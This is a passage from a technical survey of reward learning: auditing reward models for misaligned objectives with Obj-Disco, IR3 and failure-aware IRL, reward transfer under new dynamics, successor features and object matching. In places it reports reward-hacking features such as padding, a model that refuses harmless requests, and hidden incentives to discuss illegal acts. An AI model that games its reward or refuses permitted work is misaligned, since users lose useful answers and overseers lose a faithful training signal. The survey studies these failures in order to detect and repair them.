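The researchers ran Obj-Disco 34 times and had a language model check each resulting list of objectives for a misaligned one. Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8 percent of the runs, compared with 44.1 percent for a list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance and none for the method that used a random sample. Obj-Disco also appeared to benefit from the intermediate checkpoints. In a smaller comparison, it found misaligned objectives in three of four runs with all the checkpoints,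 but in only one of four with just the first and last.

A single search would thus miss the problem about 41 percent of the time. If runs are independent, three searches would all miss it about 7 percent of the time, so repeating the search is an easy precaution. A good fit is also not enough for a safety check. The random-sample method sometimes nearly matched Obj-Disco at reproducing a reward, yet it never found the incentive to discuss illegal acts. An objective with a small weight adds little to the average reward, so leaving it out hardly lowers the fit, even when the behaviour matters a lot.

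### Inferring a reward from a tuned model's answers

Outsiders who want to audit a language model usually have neither its reward model nor its checkpoints, but they may still be able to compare its answers with those of the base model it was tuned from. Inferring the reward from this comparison is again inverse reinforcement learning, with the tuned model as the demonstrator.

#### Failure-aware IRL

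Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, collected 20,000 pairs of answers from small language models before and after the models were trained to be less toxic, and treated the tuned model's answer in each pair as the preferred one. Standard IRL learns from all the pairs equally, while failure-aware IRL emphasizes pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or gives nearly equal scores. A second reward term learns only from these failures and has to separate the two answers by a wider margin. The algorithm concentrates on clear errors first and subtler ones later.

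A language model trained on the recovered reward gave toxic answers about 6 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward. The best version was also better at telling toxic from non-toxic text. The evidence that it recovered the true reward is mixed, however. Patel and colleagues write that the version that finds failures without labels has the lowest STARC distance from the true reward. Their results table gives the reverse:

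| Method (maximum entropy version) | STARC distance, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.709 |
| Failures found with true toxicity labels | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter margins shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, but a smaller set helps only if it still contains the true reward. A tuned model will sometimes give the more toxic of the two answers, and the algorithm then treats the true reward's correct ranking as an error to fix. This may be why the unlabelled version did worse on STARC even though its reward was useful for training.

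Failure-aware IRL also leaves the reward unreadable. The reward is a small neural network that takes embeddings as input, lists of numbers that encode a text's meaning. The researchers can measure how well it handles insults or threats, but no named feature explains any particular score.

#### IR3

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, add a step that makes the inferred reward readable. They start from the formula that Luo and colleagues used to predict which robot failures would become more common, with the base model as $\pi_0$ and the tuned model, $\pi_E$, as the result of training. Solving it for the reward of an answer $\tau$ to prompt $x$ gives

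$$R(x,\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

An answer that became four times as likely during training must have a reward $1.39\beta$ higher than one whose probability did not change. The last term depends only on the prompt, so the answers do not determine it. The inferred rewards are therefore comparable between answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts.

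The method continues in four stages:

1. **Infer the reward.** A network sees one answer from the tuned model among four from the base model and learns to give the tuned model's answer the highest score. The unknown term is the same for all five, so it cancels out.
2. **Split it into features.** A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's last layer of activity as a sum of features. The final step from activity to reward is linear, so each feature gets a fixed weight, as in SARM.
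3. **Find the suspicious features.** The user supplies about 100 to 500 answers that earn a high reward through some known trick, such as padding. The algorithm flags features that raise the reward of these answers and contribute at least two standard deviations more to it than they usually do.
4. **Repair the model.** Further training removes the flagged features from the reward or penalises them.

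Beigi and colleagues tested the first stage on language models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89, although they report 0.89 or higher throughout in their introduction. The two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 percent of pairs. New models trained on the inferred rewards behaved much like the originals, and GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons.

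For a model that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19 features connected with refusals, hedging and safety phrases. GPT-4o wrote the labels after seeing passages only from the examples of bad behaviour, so the labels were likely to describe that behaviour anyway. Penalising the flagged features provided stronger evidence. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful ones stayed at about 90 percent, so the features did separate excessive caution from useful caution.

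The three methods suit different situations:

| Method | What the user needs | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | The reward model's scores and saved checkpoints | A few objectives in plain language, with weights |
| Failure-aware IRL | Answers from the base and tuned models | No named features |
| IR3 | The same answers, plus labelled examples of a known fault | Labelled features connected with that fault |

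Only Obj-Disco can point to a fault that nobody had thought of. IR3 needs less access to the training process, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that its reliance on labelled examples limits its use against unexpected behaviour.

### How close this comes to a short list of named features

Obj-Disco's output comes closest to the coffee robot's list of weights, since it is a few phrases with a number beside each. A sensor or a simple count can establish whether the robot spilled a cup, but a language model has to judge whether an answer is "specific", and its judgement is as hard to inspect as the reward model's. Reward programs written by language models have the same weakness when they call an image detector. Obj-Disco's list also only approximates the reward model, and the remaining error may contain small incentives that matter. SARM's weighted sum is exact, but a reader may have to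 go through 192 terms to account for one score, and the labels don't always fit.

These studies also provide little evidence of how well people can use the features. None of them had people predict a reward model's score for a new answer, which would be the most direct test of whether they understood it. The researchers tested SARM, Obj-Disco and the two IRL methods on language models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so these methods may work less well on larger ones. For now, the methods are better at giving an auditor specific suspicions to test than at certifying that a reward model contains nothing beyond the features they found. Even a complete description of a reward model would only cover what it scores highly, which may differ from what a language model trained on it pursues.

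## Transfer when the environment works differently

Engineers often want to use a learned reward in a different environment from the one it was learned in. A company might learn a reward from recordings of people steering a delivery robot in one building, then use it in a building with different corridors or on a robot with different wheels. The goal stays the same but the dynamics change, so the robot needs a new policy. Training on the learned reward under the new dynamics can produce one, but only if maximising that reward still leads to the right behaviour.

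To measure this, suppose the agent finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ for the learned reward $\hat R$ under new dynamics $P$. Its loss is the return it misses out on, according to the true reward $R$:

$$\text{loss}(\hat R, P) = V^*_P(R) - V^{\hat\pi}_P(R).$$

The first term is the highest return that any policy can achieve under $P$, and the second is the return of $\hat\pi$. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ under each of them. This definition depends only on behaviour, so a learned reward may transfer perfectly even if its values look odd.

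### How transfer fails

On the chain from A to B to a goal, the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Potential shaping turned this into an equivalent reward of 4.5 for moving from A to B and −4 for moving from B to the goal. If a learning algorithm returns this shaped reward as a function of states and actions, the agent receives 4.5 for choosing "forward" at A, wherever that leads. This makes no difference in the original environment, because "forward" at A always leads to B there.

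Now someone locks the door between A and B. Choosing "forward" leaves the agent at A, but it still receives a learned reward of 4.5 each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that chooses "forward" forever has a learned return of $4.5/(1-0.9) = 45$. A three-move detour still reaches the goal, but its return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ under both the true and learned rewards, if the squares along the way have zero potential. An agent trained on the learned reward will therefore stay at the door and get a true return of zero.

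Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem. If an action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the state $T(s,a)$, a shaped reward on states and actions is

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

This formula depends on the old dynamics $T$, so when the dynamics change, the potentials no longer cancel along a path, and the shaping can change which policy is best.

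A reward that also takes the next state as input would avoid this failure, because pushing on the locked door would count as a move from A to A, which gets zero reward. But such rewards are ambiguous in another way, which causes other problems when the dynamics change.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues solve this by letting the learned reward depend only on the current state. In the formula above, the next state's potential must then be the same whichever action the agent takes. At A, the agent can wait or walk to B, so A and B must have the same potential. At B, it can wait or walk to the goal, so B and the goal must also have the same potential. The potential is therefore the same everywhere, and shaping can only add a constant to the reward, which is harmless in a task that never ends.

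Fu and colleagues extend this argument to other environments that meet their decomposability condition. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, and the condition requires a chain of such links between every pair of states. They also assume that the true reward depends only on the state. If the demonstrator cares about effort, for example, a reward on states alone may be unable to express that.

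Their method, adversarial IRL, learns a reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$ at the same time, and combines them as

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy $\pi$ produces trajectories.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the policy's. It estimates the probability that a move came from the demonstrator as $e^{f}/(e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s))$, so training the classifier means adjusting $g$ and $h$.
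3. The policy trains on the reward $f - \log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is higher for moves that look more like the demonstrator's.

When the policy matches the demonstrator, the classifier can do no better than assign a probability of one half, so $f$ must equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. An agent trained on $f$ would copy the demonstrator, even if that meant walking into a locked door, so Fu and colleagues keep only $g$ for use in new environments. They prove that if each action has a certain outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the long-run value of each state, both up to a constant.

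*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested transfer in three settings. In the first, small random environments with 16 states, the version of adversarial IRL whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new random dynamics. A version whose reward also depended on actions did only slightly better than acting at random. In the second, the agent had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved, switching the open path from the left to the right. Only agents trained on state-only rewards from adversarial IRL reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards encouraged the agent to take the old, blocked path.

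The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. When trained on the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, with an average score of 130.3. Copying the original demonstrator's policy scored −58.8, and an earlier adversarial method with a state-only reward scored about −43. But training on the true reward scored 315.5, so Fu and colleagues' phrase "optimal or near-optimal behavior" overstates the ant's result.

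Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance when the dynamics don't change. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

### When a state-only reward is identifiable

Other researchers who used adversarial IRL have sometimes found that its rewards transfer poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the method itself is not at fault. They replace the decomposability condition with the requirement that

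$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, averaged over actions. They prove that a large random transition matrix almost always meets this condition. They therefore blame poor transfer on the reinforcement learning algorithms used in training. Their remedy is to learn the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, which makes training more stable, and then to train the new agent with one that reuses old data, which needs fewer trials. They report that this combination significantly improved transfer.

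However, their condition does not guarantee transfer. An environment that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use for another purpose provides a counterexample. It has two rooms, and the agent earns 1 point for each step it spends in room 1. Whatever the agent does, it has a 75 percent chance of being in room 0 at the next step. The rank of $P - I$ is 1, as the condition requires, but the agent's actions have no effect. They therefore give no evidence of which room it prefers, and a learned reward of −1 for room 1 fits the demonstrations perfectly.

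The two rooms are also linked, so decomposability isn't enough either when outcomes are uncertain. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore states the adversarial IRL result only for deterministic dynamics.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a condition that handles this case. As Rolland and colleagues restate it, the researcher subtracts the transition matrix of every other action from that of one reference action and stacks the differences. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if the stacked matrix has rank $|S| - 1$. In practice, identifiability depends on whether the agent's choices affect where it goes. In the two-room example they don't, so all the differences are zero, the rank is 0, and the reward correctly fails the test.

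### What one environment cannot guarantee

Skalse and Abate prove that, without restrictions on the reward, demonstrations in one environment cannot guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to any environment with different dynamics. Their theorem covers all data that do not determine how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, including the behaviour of optimal and noisily optimal demonstrators. If the dynamics differ in even one state, some rewards that fit the data have the wrong best policies in the new environment, and some are as far apart as the STARC distance allows.

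In their example, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When it chooses "right", it moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. The other actions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for any step to the right, diagonal or not, and −1 for any step to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight step to the right, 2 for a diagonal one, and the opposite values for the matching steps to the left. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" has the same expected reward under both, because $(-1+2+2)/3 = 1$. If the grid stops being slippery, diagonal steps no longer happen, and the second function rewards the agent for going left.

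Even a tiny change in the dynamics can have this effect if the rewards are large enough. Suppose the delivery robot's wheels slip 5 percent of the time, and the learned reward is 1,000 for a slip and −51.6 for a successful step. An attempt to move forward earns about 1 point on average. If better tyres cut slipping to 4 percent, the average falls to about −9.5, so the robot has a reason to stay where it is. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor.

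These theorems describe the worst case, so they don't imply that a learning algorithm will return such a strange reward. A person who saw 1,000 points for slipping would probably reject it. Skalse and Abate note that an algorithm that prefers simple rewards may do better if the true reward is also simple. The theorem about dynamics assumes that rewards may depend on the next state, so it doesn't apply if both the true and the learned reward depend only on states and actions. Such rewards can still fail because of shaping, as the locked door example shows.

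### Demonstrations from two environments

Demonstrations of the same goal under two different dynamics can remove the ambiguity in the reward if the dynamics meet Rolland and colleagues' rank condition. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment gives the same shaped reward as using another potential in the second. No demonstration in either environment could then distinguish the shaped reward from the original.

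Transfer to a particular third environment doesn't require recovering the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the first two environments will work in the third if and only if demonstrations from the third would not narrow down the reward. One can check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices, without collecting those demonstrations.

They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, each combining a position with a wind direction. Since the agent cannot influence the wind, they could not recover the full reward. But after observing four demonstrators under different wind distributions, they could train an optimal agent for any other distribution. They suspect the number four is linked to the number of wind directions.

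Another test used a standard economic model in which a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The researchers observed one firm whose productivity shocks had a standard deviation of 0.02 and another at 0.04. They could not recover the reward, but they could predict how a firm would behave with a standard deviation of 0.6. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they recovered the weights exactly: 1 for sales, 1 for remaining capital and −1 for investment.

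### Transfer from limited data

All these results assume that the researcher knows each demonstrator's exact action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with a limited number of demonstrations, a reward can pass the rank test and still transfer badly.

Their example adds a second environment to the one with two rooms. In the new environment, the agent is next in room 0 with probability 25 percent, except that one action in room 0 raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$. Any $\beta$ above zero satisfies the rank condition. If $\beta$ is 0.01, a noisily optimal demonstrator who prefers room 1 will choose that action about 49.8 percent of the time, and one with the opposite preference will choose it about 50.2 percent of the time. A researcher would need roughly 100,000 observed choices to distinguish the two demonstrators reliably.

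A mistake here lowers the agent's total reward in a third environment, where the agent can stay in room 1 indefinitely and returns there one step after leaving. If the agent starts in room 1 and always stays, it earns a discounted total of 10 points at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent trained on the opposite reward leaves whenever it can and earns only about 5.3.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how different two environments are. For each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour unaffected form a flat surface in the space of all reward functions, and the angles are those between the two surfaces. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so the surfaces always share that direction and the first principal angle is zero. The second angle, $\theta$, measures how far the surfaces diverge apart from that shared direction. If it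 is small, the surfaces are nearly parallel, and a small error in estimating behaviour can produce a large error in the reward.

Suppose each demonstrator's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward. The loss in any new environment is then at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the task and on how random the demonstrators are. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 91 times larger. The constant can also make the bound useless in practice. In the standard noise model, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and at a discount factor of 0.9 it can easily reach hundreds of millions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and note that they apply to the worst case.

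In experiments on a windy grid, one demonstrator acted under a north wind and the other under an east wind. As the wind got stronger, the angle between the two environments grew, and the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions switched around.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers to sufficiently similar dynamics with a small loss. They consider only rewards on states and actions, and limit how large those rewards can be, which rules out the delivery robot's 1,000 points for slipping. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem.

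### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Changing a robot's surroundings is often cheaper for a lab than paying a skilled person to demonstrate the task again. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environment for each demonstration from a fixed set. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$.

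They measure the information that an environment provides by the curvature of the best achievable value,

$$H_P(w) = \nabla^2_w V_P^*(w),$$

where the value includes a bonus for varied behaviour. High curvature means that a small change in the weights would noticeably change the demonstrator's behaviour. If the curvature is zero for some change in the weights, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it.

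Demonstrations are most informative where the choice is hard, as the delivery robot's two routes show. For the weight on being near people, the curvature is the variance of the near-person total across trips. The demonstrator takes the lobby, with a total of 1.71, on one trip in ten and the corridor, with a total of 0, on the rest, so the curvature is $0.1\times 0.9\times 1.71^2 \approx 0.26$. In a building where the same demonstrator split their trips evenly between two such routes, it would be about 0.73. If the corridor were closed, every trip would go through the lobby, and the curvature would be zero.

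The algorithm has two phases:

1. **Warm-up.** It asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights.
2. **Active selection.** It compares the information each environment would provide with the information already collected, and chooses the one with the most to add. It then updates the weights and repeats.

With a single weight, the comparison is the new curvature divided by the total so far. With several weights, the algorithm looks for the combination with the largest ratio. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, an environment's loss is at most this ratio times a factor that is the same for all environments. So the environment that would add the most curvature relative to the total is also the one where the current reward could cause the largest loss.

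As a result, the bound on the worst loss across the set shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are in the set, although a larger set can need a longer warm-up. For environments outside the set, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that no environment in the set can reveal, and further demonstrations don't reduce this term.

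In the first experiments, the researchers generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states each. Some sets were evenly varied, meaning that all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while others were unevenly varied, with some environments much alike and others very different. The researchers measured the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations.

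| How the environments were chosen | Loss × 100, evenly varied set | Loss × 100, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the improvement came from using several environments, and active selection behaved much like cycling through them in turn. Active selection helped more when the environments varied unevenly, and it made no difference when all ten provided the same information.

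The second experiment used 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. The theoretical guarantee requires a warm-up, so it does not cover this version. Active selection with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

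The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. A person selecting mazes by hand would probably have rejected these.

The demonstrators in these experiments were simulated and followed the noise model the algorithm assumes. The features were also simpler than a real robot's, with one for each combination of state and action. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural networks by treating the last layer's inputs as features, but they have not tested this.

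*ConTraIRL* (2026) uses neural networks to learn from demonstrations in several environments. It trains one representation to capture the dynamics and another to capture the goal. This lets it handle a new environment whose dynamics and goal each appeared in the demonstrations, but never together. It achieved the highest normalised return of the methods compared on four simulated control benchmarks, and improved success rates in simulated tasks where a robot assists a person.

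## Transfer when the task itself changes

Even if the dynamics stay the same, a new task may change the goal or include objects that no feature of the learned reward describes. How much of the old reward carries over depends on what is new:

| What is new | Example | What transfer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Only the setting | The coffee robot starts work on another floor | Weights that the old data really determined, and features that still mean the same |
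| The weights | The new floor has carpets, so spills matter more | Features that can express the new goal, and evidence about the new weights |
| The objects | Someone asks the robot to carry soup | A way to decide which old feature, if any, covers the new object |

A task can be new in several of these ways at once. When the task changes from a cooking game to donations, for example, hardly any of the original objects remain.

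### The same weights in a new setting

Reusing the weights unchanged requires no new data, but it can fail if the old data left a weight undetermined, as when the recipient was present at every recorded delivery. Merker and colleagues' robot asked for new demonstrations in such cases. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons instead. Its robot looks for statistical signs that the teaching data underspecified a feature and corrects its estimate of the weights to allow for this. When it then asks which of two trajectories is better, it directs the person's attention to that feature.

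A weight can also be right in one context and wrong in another. If people want the robot to keep further away when the coffee is hot, no single weight on nearness suits both hot and cold cups. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) keeps the named features but learns from comparisons how the context should change each feature's value. Its rewards were more accurate than those of neural networks that learned the whole reward from preferences, though one of these networks came fairly close when the context affected only one feature.

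### Scoring old policies with new weights

If the weights change, the agent usually needs a new policy, but it may not have to learn one from scratch. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store the feature totals that each old policy can expect. These successor features are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, with a separate list for every state $s$ and first action $a$:

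$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_{t+1}\,\Big|\,s,a,\pi\right].$$

Here $\phi_{t+1}$ is the list of features after $t+1$ steps. The return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$ is $\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$ for any weights $w$, so scoring an old policy on a new task takes only a dot product.

Suppose a robot collects mail in a corridor. A letter lies one step to its left and a parcel two steps to its right. The features count letters and parcels collected, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot has already learned one policy for letters, with weights (1, 0), and one for parcels, with weights (0, 1). Under each policy, the robot waits once it has collected the item that policy was learned for.

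| Stored policy | First move | Letter total | Parcel total | Score with (1, 1) | Score with (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Letters | Right | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Parcels | Left | 1 | 0.729 | 1.729 | −0.271 |
| Parcels | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At every step, the robot scores each possible move under every stored policy and takes the move with the highest score. If letters and parcels are both worth 1, it goes left, picks up the letter and then heads for the parcel. This earns 1.729, the maximum possible, whereas the letter policy alone would earn 1 and the parcel policy alone 0.9. If the robot should leave the letter for someone else, the letter's weight is −1 and the robot goes right.

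Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalized policy improvement. They prove that it does at least as well as every stored policy if the stored totals are exact. If each estimated return is off by at most $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They also limit the loss compared with the best policy for the new weights:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\right),$$

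where $w_j$ are the weights of the old tasks and $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature list in any one step. The bound captures the idea that an agent should do well on a task close to one it has solved, but it can be very loose. For the mail robot with weights (1, 1), it allows a loss of 20 when the best possible return is 1.729 and the actual loss is zero.

In the main experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The values of the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Successor features gave more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which gave roughly twice that of ordinary learning. Features that a network had learned from the first 20 tasks gave good results sooner than hand-made features that described the reward exactly. Barreto and colleagues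 suggest that the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent more guidance. Features active almost everywhere would also be harder to interpret than a count of objects.

A second experiment used a simulated arm with 12 target positions. The arm trained on four of them and also improved at reaching the other eight. This is a weaker test of new goals than it sounds, because the designers had already included the distance to each of the 12 targets in the feature list. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features.

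The stored totals also depend on the dynamics. If someone locks a door between the robot and the parcel, the weights are still right but the parcel totals are wrong, and the robot may walk to the door and stop.

### Inferring new weights from demonstrations

People often cannot state the new weights, but can demonstrate the new goal. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, combined successor features with maximum entropy IRL for this purpose. Their method, BASIS, works as follows:

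1. The agent practises several tasks with known rewards. A neural network learns features $\phi$ that all the tasks share and the successor features $\psi$, along with separate weights for each task.
2. When a demonstrator pursues a new goal, the agent starts from the average of the old weights.
3. It adjusts $w$ and $\psi$ to make the demonstrator's actions probable, assuming that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\psi(s,a)\cdot w}$.
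4. A penalty keeps $\psi$ consistent with the features, so that each total equals the current features plus the discounted total from the next step. The inferred reward is then $\phi\cdot w$.

Fixing $\phi$ after practice narrows the set of candidate rewards. Many shaped versions of the reward would fit the demonstrations, but most are probably not weighted sums of the features the agent has learned.

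In one test, the agent practised collecting one kind of fruit at a time, then watched a demonstrator who preferred red fruit 80 percent of the time and orange 20 percent. The other tests involved driving on a highway and a roundabout with new combinations of speed, distance and lane preference. Abdulhai and colleagues report that BASIS learned accurate rewards from fewer than 100 demonstrations. On the highway, it predicted the true reward better than the other methods after a single demonstration. In the fruit test, it reached its best accuracy after 100 demonstrations, and the other methods were still less accurate after 1,000.

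Good behaviour took much more data. Even after 10,000 fruit-picking demonstrations, the agent's return was 15 points below the demonstrator's 40, though this was the best result of the methods compared. Practice explains only part of the advantage. A version without practice matched or beat all three other methods in the fruit and highway tests, but did poorly on the roundabout. Abdulhai and colleagues note that someone has to choose practice tasks relevant to the goals demonstrators will have.

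### New weights for each person

Different people can want different things from the same system. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, treat each new user of a language model as a new set of weights on shared features:

$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot w_h,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $h$ the person. A network learns $\phi$ from many people's comparisons, with a label to show which comparisons came from the same person. For a new user, the features stay fixed and ordinary logistic regression fits $w_h$ to a few of that user's choices.

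The main test used simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The network learned 32 features of its own from the choices of 60 people, without access to these properties. The table shows how often the models predicted the choices of 500 new people.

| Reward model | Comparisons from each new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
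| One reward for everyone | None | 62.6% |
| One reward for everyone, last layer refitted | 10 | 62.9% |
| Shared features | 5 | 58.9% |
| Shared features | 10 | 70.5% |
| Shared features | 30 | 76.6% |
| Shared features | 90 | 79.0% |

A personal reward learned from five comparisons was worse than the common one, but one learned from ten was clearly better. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model hardly helped, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given ten of a person's choices in the prompt. The method matched or beat the common reward in most cases when existing reward models replaced the simulated people. The study did not fit weights to individual real users.

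Barreto and colleagues also work out how to collect the training data. With $m$ people and $n$ comparisons from each, the variance of the estimated prediction error is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the error varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ how much the average error differs between people. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.05, and the budget is 6,000 comparisons. Asking 6,000 people one question each makes the variance about 21 times smaller than asking 60 people 100 questions each. Further questions to the same people cannot reveal what everyone else prefers.

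The weights are harder to read than the coffee robot's because the features have no names and training does not determine what each one represents. Suppose one feature measures length and another formality, and a person has weights of (2, 0). Replacing the features with their sum and difference, and the weights with (1, 1), leaves every reward the same. The first version shows that the person cares only about length, but a reader of the second could think they have two separate concerns. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed qualities such as safety, which would at least have names.

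### Matching new objects to old features

Neither old nor new weights help with an object that the features do not cover. Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and now finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a broomstick on the table. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model, GPT-4o, to decide which of them the robot should treat like the paintbrush:

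1. The language model compares the person's demonstrations with reference trajectories in the same scenes, such as those of a planner that always takes the shortest path. It sees named measurements for both, and describes the intention behind the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
2. For each new object, it judges whether the object is relevant to that intention. If so, it matches the object to one from training. Otherwise it marks it as a distractor.
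3. The robot scores each possible trajectory $\xi$ as if it involved the matched objects, using $R(f(\xi))$, where $f$ makes the substitution. The features and weights stay the same.

The stated intention matters because the same demonstration can fit several intentions. If the person meant "set aside painting supplies", watercolours would count as equivalent to the paintbrush, but clay would not.

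The researchers tested GIFT on a simulated seven-jointed arm, using more than 50 objects divided between training and testing. The reward was a weighted sum learned with maximum entropy IRL. The arm had to keep drinks away from things that water could damage, sweep paper away from a spill, pack a backpack with art supplies or reading material, and put valuables or electronics in a drawer. The score was how often the reward was higher for the better of two trajectories, as determined by simulated preferences.

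GIFT improved on the next best method by 7 percent on the drinks and spill tasks, and by 20 percent on the backpack and drawer tasks. Two of the other methods matched objects by how similar they looked or how similar their descriptions were, and confused the toothbrush and the broomstick with the paintbrush, and a paper ring with a diamond one. Another method used the same language model without the inferred intention, and often missed relevant objects. In tests on a real robot arm with objects held out from training, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone with the valuables.

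Amin and colleagues prove that if the reward changes smoothly with similarity, the error from matching is limited by how dissimilar the matched situations are. But GPT-4o judges similarity as yes or no, so a matched object counts as perfectly similar, and the bound guarantees zero error only if GPT-4o is right. The object also takes on the full reward of its match, so if the robot matches a cheap watch to a diamond ring, it will value the two equally.

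The matching produces one sentence about the intention and a list of object pairs, which a person can check. A user who reads "clay: treat as paintbrush" can spot a mistake before the robot moves. However, the robot does not yet ask for help when the language model is unsure, and the researchers note that the inferred intention can be too broad or too narrow. The experiments also supplied the objects' names, whereas a real robot would have to recognise the objects from its camera.

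### Reward models with no list of features

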